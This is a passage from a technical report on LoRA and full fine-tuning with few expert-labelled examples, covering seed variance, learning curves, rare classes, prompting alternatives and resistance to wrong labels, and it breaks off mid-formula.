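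The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models. Even rank 1 trains millions of parameters on those 300 reports, so many different settings fit the training data perfectly, and the outcome depends on which one the training reaches. LoRA may still help here because it can change the pretrained weights in only a few directions. But the random numbers in A add a source of chance that full fine-tuning lacks. Thinking Machines showed that the first training step changes the weights by the average of r random terms, one for each pair of row and column. If the terms are independent, the spread of that average is a quarter as large at rank 32 as at rank 2.

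Experiments disagree on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning varies more between seeds. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning varied less than LoRA at every rank when a 60-million-parameter model was trained to turn questions into database queries. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, found the opposite when they tuned image models to find man-made objects in sonar pictures of the seabed. LoRA's scores varied about half as much as those of full fine-tuning, and the two methods' average scores were too close to separate. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

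| Model | Seeds | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety encoder, first learning rates | 15 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Safety encoder, better learning rates | 15 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Database queries, rank 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Database queries, rank 32 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Sonar images, large vision model | 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sonar images, small vision model | 3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The first two rows suggest that a badly chosen learning rate can cause much of LoRA's instability. In the database experiment, rank 2 also hadn't learned the task properly. It averaged 31 per cent, against 59 at rank 32 and 70 for full fine-tuning, and results tend to vary a lot between runs that have only partly learned a task.

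Three seeds are also too few to measure spread. *AQLoRA* (2026) compared a new version of QLoRA with the original on phi-1.5, a small language model. After three runs of each, the variance of one version was 71 times that of the other. The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each and to 1.2 after six. The twofold difference in spread in the sonar experiment could shrink in the same way. *AQLoRA* also ran one seed three times, and the scores varied as widely as those from six different seeds, because the software's default routines don't give identical results each time. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee that a hospital can reproduce its own model.

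When results vary widely between seeds, it takes many runs to tell whether a change has helped. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA to make a 35-billion-parameter model reason in Greek. The seed affected accuracy more than any of the changes to the data or the training recipe. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

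### Below 1,000 examples

The strongest evidence on small training sets is from 2022 and concerns a small model. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-base on 12 general language tasks. They used 20 seeds for each of the smaller tasks and 10 for the largest, and kept the validation data strictly separate from the test data. The figures below are average scores, mostly accuracy.

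| Examples per task | Tasks | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Inserted layers | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.4 |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 8 points on the three smallest tasks and trailed it slightly on the rest, which fits the idea that full fine-tuning needs more data to make use of its extra trainable parameters. But the lead comes from only two of the three tasks. On the third, WSC, full fine-tuning, LoRA and inserted layers all scored exactly 63.46 in every run, which suggests that the models gave the same answer to every question.

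LoRA's results were also about as variable as full fine-tuning's, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 4.6 points respectively for the average over the three tasks. LoRA varied less on CB, a task of judging whether a text commits its writer to a claim (9.6 against 13.3), but more on COPA, a task of choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects (9.1 against 3.4). Full fine-tuning's small spread on COPA is not an advantage, because it averaged 54.7 per cent, barely above guessing.

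Chen and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons had overstated the performance of parameter-efficient methods, because researchers had used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the score. Repeating that mistake on a task with a few thousand examples raised the score of prefix tuning from 57.8 to 67.2 and LoRA from 75.1 to 77.7, but full fine-tuning only from 79.3 to 79.6. The mistake is more tempting when data is scarce, because holding back separate validation data leaves even less for training.

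A newer experiment with a larger model had a different result. Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on training sets of 8 to 8,192 examples. When the task was to label each word's part of speech, full fine-tuning did well with as few as 16 examples, while LoRA at rank 4 learned little from 16 and needed about 64. At 128 examples, the two differed only slightly on four such tagging tasks. With 64 examples, putting them in the untuned model's prompt beat both.

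Bohnet and colleagues also compared LoRA ranks on 8 to 128 cleanly labelled examples. Models of every rank labelled their training examples perfectly within 200 steps, so a lower rank did not prevent memorising, and models with higher ranks did better on new text. The comparison with full fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because the researchers showed single runs and used only one learning rate for LoRA, 0.005. That learning rate may explain LoRA's failure at 16 examples, since its scores fell sharply in the safety experiment when the learning rate was wrong.

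Neither experiment used medical, legal or scientific text, and their results conflict on which method does better on the smallest sets. Neither gives good reason to think that LoRA makes results steadier below 1,000 examples. A hospital with 300 correctly labelled reports can still choose LoRA because it takes less compute, and use what it saves to try several learning rates and seeds. If its results vary as much as those of Chen and colleagues, a single run could easily score 5 or 10 points above or below the average.

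## How many expert-labelled examples are enough?

A hospital that has tuned a model on 300 expert-labelled reports may wonder whether to pay for another 300. Researchers estimate the benefit of more examples with a learning curve, which plots the score on a fixed test set against the number of training examples. Most curves rise steeply and then flatten, so the early part gives some idea of how much further labelling would help. How many examples are enough also depends on what the tuned model has to beat, which could be the untuned model, a simple program that counts words, or a stronger model with the same examples in its prompt.

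### Extrapolating a learning curve

The usual formula for a learning curve is

accuracy(n) = a − b·n^(−c),

where n is the number of training examples. As n grows, the term b·n^(−c) shrinks towards zero, so a is the ceiling that the accuracy approaches. The constant b sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and c sets how fast it closes the gap. Each time n doubles, the remaining gap shrinks by the same factor, 2^(−c), and so does the gain from one doubling to the next.

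Suppose a model scores 70 per cent with 50 labelled reports, 76 with 100 and 80 with 200. The gain fell from 6 points to 4, so each doubling brings two-thirds of the previous gain, which makes c about 0.58. Further doublings should add 2.7 points, then 1.8, then 1.2 and so on, for a total of 8 points, so the ceiling is 88 per cent. The formula predicts 82.7 per cent for 400 reports and 84.4 for 800, and reaching 87 would take about 7,000. At the speed of the physician in Weng and colleagues' study, going from 200 to 400 reports would take six hours of labelling and add 2.7 points.

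Small errors in the scores change this forecast greatly. If the model had scored 79 with 200 reports, the ceiling would be 82 per cent, while a score of 81 would put it at 106 per cent, which is impossible. On a test set of 135 cases, one point is little more than a single case. A usable fit therefore needs more than three training-set sizes, and each score should be an average over several seeds and several random subsets. The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts and that the engineer trains the model equally well at every size, but a learning rate that works well for 300 examples may work badly for 50.

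### LoRA against a word-count classifier

In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) measured learning curves on one person's inbox. An email agent has to judge five things about each message: its type, its urgency, whether it needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours, and whether it is noise. The owner labelled 722 emails in Italian and English. The owner is the best judge of what is urgent in that inbox, but labelled the emails while reviewing a model's proposals, which may have biased the labels towards those proposals.

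Lucca set aside 135 emails and used them only for testing. From the other 587, Lucca drew training sets of 50 to 400 emails, each contained in the next larger one. Emails from the same conversation were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data. Lucca used LoRA to tune Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, small models from Together AI that choose between fixed answers. Training used rank 16, a learning rate of 0.0002 and two seeds, and Lucca ran the larger model at only three training set sizes.

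The comparison model was much simpler and had no pretraining. It counted the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in an email, gave less weight to those common across all emails, and used logistic regression to learn how strongly each one indicated each answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two seeds. The last three columns average the three yes-or-no questions.

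| Training emails | Type: word counts | Type: 0.8B | Type: 4B | Yes/no: word counts | Yes/no: 0.8B | Yes/no: 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1 | 49.3 | – | 86.5 | 76.9 | – |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 70.4 | – | 88.9 | 87.4 | – |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | – | 89.8 | 87.7 | – |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |

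Lucca registered five hypotheses on 5 November 2026, before any LoRA run, and the results refuted four of them. Lucca expected the 4B model to beat the word-count classifier on message type by at least 3 points at every size from 300 emails up. Its lead was 2.6 points at 400 emails, less than one email short of the margin, and 3.3 points at 587. Lucca also expected the 0.8B model never to beat the classifier on type, but it did at the three largest sizes. The third refuted hypothesis was that no system would recognise the two rarest types, and the fourth concerned calibration. The fifth hypothesis, that the type curve would level off at 300 to 400 emails, held for the 0.8B model. The 4B model was tested at too few sizes to tell.

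In fact, the 0.8B model's accuracy on type rose by only 0.7 points between 300 and 400 emails, then dropped by 4.4 points with all 587. The drop is about six emails out of 135, so it could be chance. The classifier's score also dropped. The formula above can't describe a falling curve, and it would have failed earlier too. Fitted to the scores at 50, 100 and 200 emails, it gives a ceiling of 71 per cent, but the model scored 77.8 per cent with 300, so someone who had trusted the fit would have stopped labelling too soon.

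On the yes-or-no questions, which trigger the agent's actions, the word-count classifier averaged higher than the LoRA models at every training-set size. The only question on which it led at every size was whether an email needs a reply. With all the labels, it scored 96.3 per cent on that question, against 91.5 and 90.4 for the LoRA models. With 400 labels, the 0.8B model scored 88.1 per cent on it, and its accuracy and macro-F1 exactly matched those of a program that always gives the more common answer. On whether an email needs action within 48 hours, the 0.8B model led from 100 to 400 labels but fell behind with all of them.

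The classifier also took 0.7 milliseconds per question, while the LoRA models took 306 and 1,681 milliseconds on a graphics processor. LoRA did worse in a preliminary study, in which Lucca tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, on message type alone. The tuned model scored 1.8 to 7.3 points below a similar classifier at every training-set size.

LoRA might have done better with a more careful setup. Lucca used one learning rate at every size, which lowered LoRA's score by several points in the safety experiment by Alderete and colleagues. The classifier also gave rare answers extra weight during training, while the LoRA models did not, and it read whole emails, while the LoRA models read at most 1,024 tokens. Lucca lists both of these differences between the classifier and LoRA among several untested explanations for the result. Radiology reports may also suit a word-counting classifier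 less well than emails do, because a finding and its denial share most of their words. Even so, the classifier takes very little compute to train, so a hospital has good reason to try one before it tunes a language model.

### How many examples of each class

A dataset can have many labels overall but too few in the classes that matter. Lucca's 587 training emails included only eight spam emails and seven offers, and the word-count classifier never predicted either type. The LoRA models reached an F1 of at least 0.3 on one of them in 7 of 36 cases. Recognising rare types better gave the 4B model a lead in macro-F1, 58.1 against 40.6. But the test set held only two spam emails and one offer, so each success depends on one or two emails. Only the 4B model trained on all the labels found spam under both seeds.

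Lucca's preliminary study gave 15 examples per class as the minimum, but the evidence for this is weak. In a trial run, a word-count classifier reached an F1 of 0.36 on offers after training on eight examples. A system from the payments company PayPal shows that even far more than 15 examples may not be enough.

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 64 to tune Llama 3.1 8B on 219 examples. The model checks transcripts of an automated collections agent against company rules and fills in 18 fields. One field is a pass or fail on how the agent classified the outcome of the conversation. About a third of the training examples, roughly 70, were fails, yet the tuned model output "pass" for all 53 test transcripts. It still scored 90.6 per cent on this field, because only five of the 53 were fails.

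Manoharan and colleagues report 83 per cent accuracy overall and 100 per cent on the field they call most critical, whether the agent used an exact phrase to identify itself. They credit the 100 per cent to 20 synthetic training examples with slightly wrong phrases. But a fixed rule searches each transcript for the phrase and overrides the model's answer, so the score doesn't show what the model learned. A compliance expert judged the 53 test transcripts by marking the system's answers right or wrong, which can be more lenient than labelling the transcripts without seeing the answers. The researchers also conclude that the system is as accurate as much larger commercial models, although they compared only cost and speed.

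A hospital aiming for 15 examples per class would have to label many reports to find enough rare cases. A finding present in 2 per cent of reports, like the pneumothorax in the earlier example, would appear about six times in 300 reports, so collecting 15 cases would take about 750. Spam was so rare in Lucca's inbox that finding 15 examples would have meant labelling about 1,100 emails. The test set needs rare cases too, or nobody can tell whether the model has learned to recognise them.

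### Where other learning curves flatten

In studies of other tasks, the gains faded after somewhere between 100 and 500 examples. In an early study of entity recognition, *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), Majdik, Graham and colleagues trained models to mark the people and organisations named in the conflict-of-interest statements of medical papers. They drew 2,500 random training sets from 343 labelled statements and used them to tune RoBERTa, two other BERT-like models and GPT-2 by ordinary fine-tuning, not LoRA. To find where the gains faded, they fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to each model's results. The bend came at 439 to 448 sentences for the three BERT-like models and at 527 for GPT-2. At published labelling speeds, 450 sentences would take one to four hours to label.

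These numbers are less exact than they look, because the method would place a bend somewhere even on a smooth curve. Two annotators labelled the 147 test statements with near-perfect agreement, but the researchers seem to have used the same statements to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the scores. They also warn that genes or symptoms may need more examples than people and companies, which are common in pretraining text. Scores fell when the training sentences contained more names than usual, so a hospital that labels only reports full of findings may get a worse model.

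On a harder task, a model's score can stop improving while it is still low. Dey, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition*, tuned models to find the consequences of opioid use in Reddit posts, such as withdrawal or a lost job. Their best model was DeBERTa-large, another relative of BERT, again with ordinary fine-tuning. Its score improved little after about 500 posts, half of the training data, and levelled off at an F1 of only 0.61 on 278 test posts, even though partly correct passages earned partial credit. Two annotators with linguistic training had labelled the posts, following a guide refined by a subject expert, and they agreed well (κ = 0.81). Dey and colleagues conclude that better ways of building in expert knowledge may help more than additional labels.

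The evidence on LoRA suggests smaller numbers. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, used LoRA with 4-bit weights to tune several open models on 50 to 1,500 examples. The 11 tasks included judging whether a tweet was about content moderation. FLAN-T5 XL gained 7.7 points of accuracy from 50 examples and 12.4 from 100. LLaMA-1 got worse on some tasks at first and recovered at around 250 examples, which the researchers recommend for open models. The early loss may have come from too little training. The researchers made three passes over the data at every sample size and updated the model once per eight examples, so 50 examples gave only about 20 updates. Trained political science students labelled the test sets of 100 to 843 texts. The researchers scored only the texts on which two students agreed, which removes many of the hard cases.

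The smallest training sets come from Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction*. They used LoRA to train four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to extract facts about historical figures from Hunan, China. After 50 passes through the data, Qwen3-8B scored 87.3 out of 100 with 50 examples, 89.4 with 100 and 89.0 with 150. For each of the other three models, the score varied by less than a point across the three sizes.

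The experiment also shows that the effect of longer training can easily be mistaken for the effect of more data. After ten passes, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5 with 50 examples and 87.6 with 100, but the run with 100 examples had twice as many training steps. After 20 passes through the 50 examples it scored 85.9, so more than half of the apparent benefit of the extra data came from longer training.

The test set had only 30 hand-labelled texts, and the score combined 14 fields, such as date of birth and achievements. Hao and colleagues tried ten ways of weighting the fields and kept the one that spread the results furthest apart. With equal weights, the gain from tuning Qwen3-8B on 100 examples falls from 15.7 points to 11.0.

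### Putting the examples in a prompt instead

A hospital with 100 labelled reports can also put them in the prompt of a stronger model, without any training. Bohnet and colleagues found that this beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning with 64 examples. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on entity recognition with up to 500 examples in the prompt. On four datasets, including film queries and social media posts, nearly all the large models matched or beat a BERT model tuned on the full training set of thousands of examples.

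The number of labelled examples needed in the prompt depended on how the researchers chose them. When they picked the labelled sentences most similar to each new text, the gains levelled off at about 100 examples. But this method searches the whole labelled training set, so it uses far more than 100 labels. When they used the same random set for every text, the scores rose more slowly and kept improving up to 500 examples.

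Zhang and colleagues used only 100 human-labelled sentences in each of five subjects, such as politics and science. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, averaged an F1 of 62.2 with no examples in its prompt and 79.4 with the 100. GLiNER, a small model built for entity recognition, scored 77.2 after they fine-tuned it on 100 examples per subject. They also had large models label thousands of new sentences, guided by the human examples, and trained BERT on the result. In two of the subjects they varied the number of human examples from 0 to 300, and BERT's score flattened at about 75 to 100. A hospital could use this result to judge how many examples a large model needs to label text well, but it doesn't show how many are enough to fine-tune a model on them directly.

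In the opioid study, prompting did much worse. GPT-4o scored 0.44 with three similar examples in its prompt and slightly less with five, while the tuned DeBERTa scored 0.61. But DeBERTa had learned from about a thousand labelled posts, so GPT-4o might have done better with a hundred examples. GPT-4o often broke the labelling rules, for instance by marking symptoms that writers had not described as their own, and more examples might have made the rules clearer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. A small tuned model probably now needs more labels to beat prompting than these comparisons suggest.

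Small fine-tuned models can overtake prompted large models once enough expert labels accumulate. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, found this on five legal and biomedical datasets, where the prompted models did better at the start. The prompted models led again whenever the incoming texts changed in character, as hospital reports might when a department adopts a new template. The researchers built a switch that sends each text to whichever model is currently doing better, and it chose correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time in simulated changes on two mental health datasets.

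Prompting with many examples takes more computation per text than using a tuned model, because the model has to process all the examples each time. Manoharan and colleagues estimated that a 250,000-token prompt would cost at least 65 cents per transcript and their tuned model 1.3 cents. The estimate for the tuned model assumes 10,000 transcripts a day on a graphics processor that costs $134 a day. A hospital that rented the same processor for 100 reports a day would pay $1.34 per report, so prompting can be cheaper at low volumes. A hospital could therefore start by prompting with its first hundred labelled reports, keep labelling, and switch to a tuned model only when that model performs better on the hospital's own test set.

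### Borrowing an adapter from a field with more data

A group with no labels of its own might use an adapter trained on a larger collection of similar texts. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025), in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, tried this for summarisation. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on up to 1,000 examples from each of 14 datasets in science, medicine, law and news, using LoRA and five other parameter-efficient methods. They tested the adapters on 100 new texts per field from sources not used for training, such as articles in the medical journal *BMJ*.

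The table gives two scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Overlap (ROUGE) measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, and factual accuracy (FActScore) measures how far its individual claims are supported. For each field, the table compares the untuned model, the best adapter from the same field and the best combination of adapters from other fields.

| Field | Overlap: untuned | Overlap: same field | Overlap: other fields | Factual: untuned | Factual: same field | Factual: other fields |
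|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 22.7 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 97.5 |
| Medicine | 25.8 | 28.6 | 24.2 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| Law | 23.6 | 24.1 | 21.5 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| News | 24.9 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 95.6 |

Adapters from the same field raised the overlap with human summaries in all four fields, and beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter version of the model. But they lowered factual accuracy in all four, by nearly nine points for news. The news adapter came from a collection with very short summaries, so it may have taught the model more about style than subject. The best adapters generally came from datasets whose vocabulary and content resembled the new texts, and adding a second adapter from the same field didn't help. The results in the table are slightly biased towards the adapters, because it shows those that scored best on the same 100 texts.

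Adapters from other fields did worse than the untuned model on overlap, and in three of the four fields on factual accuracy. Two annotators per field (licensed physicians for medicine, master's students for the rest) compared summaries of 25 articles. They preferred the model with adapters from other fields to the untuned model in only 2 per cent of cases for science, 10 for law, 16 for news and 18 for medicine. These results suggest that the untuned model is the better fallback when no data from the field exist, although Afzal and colleagues recommend adapters from other fields.

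For law, the annotators rated summaries from the other-field adapters as equal to or better than those from the same-field adapter in 64 per cent of cases, so even a borrowed adapter from the right field may help little. The annotators did not compare the same-field adapters with the untuned model. The researchers also did not train a borrowed adapter further on a few hundred examples from the new field, although a hospital with 300 reports would most likely use one that way.

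## Does low rank keep a model from learning wrong labels?

LoRA memorises randomly flipped labels more slowly than full fine-tuning, but most of this advantage disappears if full fine-tuning stops at the right moment. When the training set has only a few thousand examples, LoRA's small number of trainable parameters can't explain the difference, because an adapter still has enough of them to memorise individual mistakes. Neither a low rank nor early stopping helps much against systematic errors, so a hospital that tunes a model on cheap automatic labels can't rely on either to keep the model from learning such errors.

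### Long training runs on flipped labels

The claim that parameter-efficient methods resist wrong labels comes mainly from Kim, Kim and Lee's *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (2024). They used SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They changed up to 60 per cent of the training labels, left the test labels alone, and tuned BERT-base for 20 passes through the data. For LoRA, they used rank 4 and adapted only the query and value matrices. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for the best of the 20 passes and then averaged over the last few.

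| Wrong labels in the training set | Full: best pass | Full: last passes | LoRA: best pass | LoRA: last passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 51.3 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| 40%, random | 50.6 | 42.9 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| 60%, random | 47.9 | 35.5 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| 40%, always the same wrong grade | 46.1 | 37.4 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| 60%, on ambiguous sentences | 44.8 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 39.8 |

With correct labels, full fine-tuning scored 53.4 and LoRA 53.6. With 60 per cent random label errors, full fine-tuning lost more than 12 points between its best pass and the end of training, while LoRA lost two. But their best passes scored almost the same, so LoRA would have had almost no advantage over full fine-tuning stopped at the right time. The best-pass scores are too high for both methods because the researchers picked the best pass on the test set.

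LoRA did better on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents. With 60 per cent random label errors, LoRA scored 81.9 on its best pass and full fine-tuning scored 78.2. But with 40 per cent errors that always went to the same wrong class, LoRA's best pass was 2.4 points behind.

The last row of the SST-5 table comes closest to real mistakes. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the correct labels, then changed labels mostly on examples where its top two grades had similar scores, always to the second-ranked grade. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning in the last passes was 10.6 points with 60 per cent random errors, but only 0.9 points with these errors. Not every parameter-efficient method shared LoRA's advantage. Inserted layers, which had about four times as many trainable parameters as LoRA, ended at 38.1 with 60 per cent random errors, only 2.6 points above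 full fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues also found a drawback to the small capacity. The loss on correctly labelled examples stayed much higher when the training set also contained wrong labels, and this gap was larger for parameter-efficient methods than for full fine-tuning. They concluded that wrong labels interfere with what a small adapter can learn from correct ones.

Part of this gap arises only because random label errors make a model less certain. If 60 per cent of similar sentences have wrong labels, a model that has memorised nothing should give the correct grade a probability of about 0.4, which means a loss of 0.92 on each correctly labelled sentence. Full fine-tuning can reduce this loss by memorising the correct labels along with the wrong ones.

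Another of their experiments is better evidence of interference. When examples that looked wrongly labelled bypassed most of the inserted layers during training, the score from the best pass rose from 47.2 to 49.9. Methods of this kind depend on finding the errors first, which is a separate problem.

### How many labels can an adapter memorise?

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers a theory of why LoRA resists wrong labels. It begins by counting how many numbers an engineer can choose freely in a low-rank update. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA's matrices B and A have r(d + k) entries together. Many pairs of B and A give the same product, however. If M is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A changes nothing. This removes r² of the choices and leaves

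r(d + k − r)

degrees of freedom. Each training example adds at least one condition that the update must meet. Steele's theorem is that once the number of examples n exceeds r(d + k − r), some ways of labelling them are out of reach for any update of rank r. The adapter then can't memorise arbitrary errors and has to fit the dominant pattern.

The bound is too high to matter for a typical specialised dataset. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, it is 8 × (8,192 − 8) = 65,472. A 32-layer model with LoRA on the query and value matrices has 64 such matrices, and so about 4.2 million degrees of freedom. A hospital might have only 1,000 to 10,000 labelled reports, which is fewer than the 16,380 degrees of freedom in even a single matrix at rank 2. The theorem therefore does not show that low rank would keep the model from learning wrong labels, at any rank the hospital is likely to use.

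As Steele points out, the theorem also doesn't show that an adapter can memorise everything below the bound. The rough estimate of two bits per parameter suggested that even a rank-1 adapter can memorise the labels of a small dataset, and an experiment supports this. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to reproduce sequences of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence holds 704 bits, and because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98 per cent of 800 sequences, or about 550,000 bits, whereas 10,000 yes-or-no labels hold at most 10,000 bits.

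How much an adapter can memorise depends heavily on where it sits. On the same model, adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53. Kim and colleagues and Steele adapted only attention matrices in their language models, a choice that favours the claim that LoRA resists memorising. But even at 0.53 bits per parameter, the rank-4 adapter on BERT-base, with about 147,000 parameters, could store about 78,000 bits, and the 8,500 or so training labels in SST-5 hold only about 20,000. This comparison is rough because it applies a measurement from one model to another.

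LoRA probably memorised less on SST-5 because it memorises slowly. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each worth 26.4 bits, among 2,000 training examples and tuned a rank-4 adapter for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. A wrong label may take even more repetitions to memorise, because it conflicts with the correct labels on similar reports, while nothing else in the data contradicted the random numbers.

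Low rank limits memorising when each example contains a lot to remember. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to recite the entries of a phone book, where each number is much longer than a wrong label. Qwen3-8B recited 2 per cent of the entries correctly at rank 1, 56 per cent at rank 8 and 99.5 per cent at rank 32. Llama-3.1-8B recited only 59 per cent correctly at rank 64.

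Steele tested the bound by training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for 50 passes on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. With wrong labels in the data, adapters of rank 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the training labels, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to fitting them all, even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong. This agrees with the theory if Steele used the whole collection, about 120,000 items. DistilBERT's twelve query and value matrices, each 768 by 768, have 73,536 degrees of freedom in total at rank 4 and 577,536 at rank 32. With 10,000 items, even rank 2 would have been above the limit.

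### Does a higher error rate call for a lower rank?

Steele also derived the rank that should give the lowest error when a share ε of the labels is wrong. The expected error is roughly

C₁r^(−2s) + C₂(1 + ε)rd/n,

where C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. The first term is the error that remains because a low-rank update can't express everything the task needs. It shrinks as the rank rises, at a speed set by the smoothness constant s. (Steele calls it α, which in LoRA already stands for the scaling constant.) The second term is the error from fitting chance features of the n examples, and it grows in proportion to the rank, much like the σ²k/n of linear regression. The total is lowest where the gain from one more unit of rank equals the loss, which gives

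r* ∝ (n / (d(1 + ε)))^(1/(2s + 1)).

More wrong labels lower the best rank, r*, but only slightly. Steele regards values of s from 1 to 2 as common. If s is 1 and 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, r* is multiplied by 1.3^(−1/3), or 0.916, so it falls by about 8 per cent, for example from 8 to 7.3. If s is 2, it falls by 5 per cent. Even if every label were wrong, the formula would lower r* by only 21 per cent when s is 1, because it treats wrong labels only as extra random scatter.

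The formula can't give a specific rank either, since nobody knows the constants. Steele tried ranks from 2 to 64 on AG News with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, found that rank 8 did best, and called this consistent with the theorem. But one dataset size and one error rate can't show how the best rank changes with either. An engineer choosing a rank for a small, noisy dataset will learn more from comparing a few ranks on validation data than from the formula.

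### Flipped labels in larger models

Steele's main accuracy tests used DistilBERT with 30 per cent random label flips. Ordinary LoRA training, run once, reached 91.5 per cent on AG News and 88.0 per cent on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. Steele reported no scores for training on correct labels, so we can't tell how much the flips lowered accuracy. Steele also left the comparison with full fine-tuning to future work. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), fully tuned BERT-base reached 92.4 per cent on AG News with 40 per cent random flips. This shows that a model can score this well without LoRA, but not that full fine-tuning is better, because BERT-base is larger than DistilBERT.

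Li and Sen (April 2026) tested larger models in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained three models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using three passes over 10,000 reviews, and tested them on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
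| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full fine-tuning | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | QLoRA, rank 8 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

QLoRA didn't protect Qwen2-0.5B from wrong labels, and the model's final accuracy was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Llama-2-7B did better, even though its rank was four times as high. This doesn't show that larger models or higher ranks are safer, because Llama-2 was also trained with a higher learning rate and for five times as many steps.

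Llama-2-7B's scores also varied widely between runs when labels were noisy. When Li and Sen repeated its training with 40 per cent of labels flipped and three other seeds, it scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent. The last score is worse than guessing, so that model must often have given the opposite answer or no valid answer. With correct labels, the same three seeds gave scores between 94.0 and 94.5 per cent. A hospital that tuned this model once on data this noisy could get an excellent classifier or a useless one, and would need correctly labelled reports to tell which.

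Li and Sen compared LoRA directly with full fine-tuning once, to check that the choice of method didn't explain the differences between their models. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9 per cent with LoRA and 75.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. If low rank protected against wrong labels, LoRA should have scored well above full fine-tuning. That it scored 1.6 points lower means little, given how much results can vary between seeds.

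The label flips in the table probably did more harm than random flips would have. In the same GPT-2 test, with 40 per cent of labels flipped, the fully tuned model scored 82.3 per cent when the flipped reviews were chosen at random and 75.5 per cent when they were chosen for their influence on the model. The table shows the second score, so the other models' drops may also come from flipping influential reviews. If these reviews resemble one another, flipping them can make wrong labels the majority among similar texts, even though most labels overall are right, and the errors then act like systematic ones.

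Errors in the text did far less harm than errors in the labels. Li and Sen added typos to about a tenth of the words in 40 per cent of the reviews, and Qwen2-0.5B still scored 94.2. A hospital can therefore worry less about misspelt reports than about wrong labels.

### Stopping before the model memorises the errors

The third of Steele's theorems concerns the order in which a model learns. Correct labels on similar texts push the parameters in the same directions, while random wrong labels push in scattered directions that partly cancel out. The shared directions therefore grow faster, and the model learns the correct pattern first. Steele puts the change to memorising at about

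t* ∝ log(1/ε) / (ησ_r),

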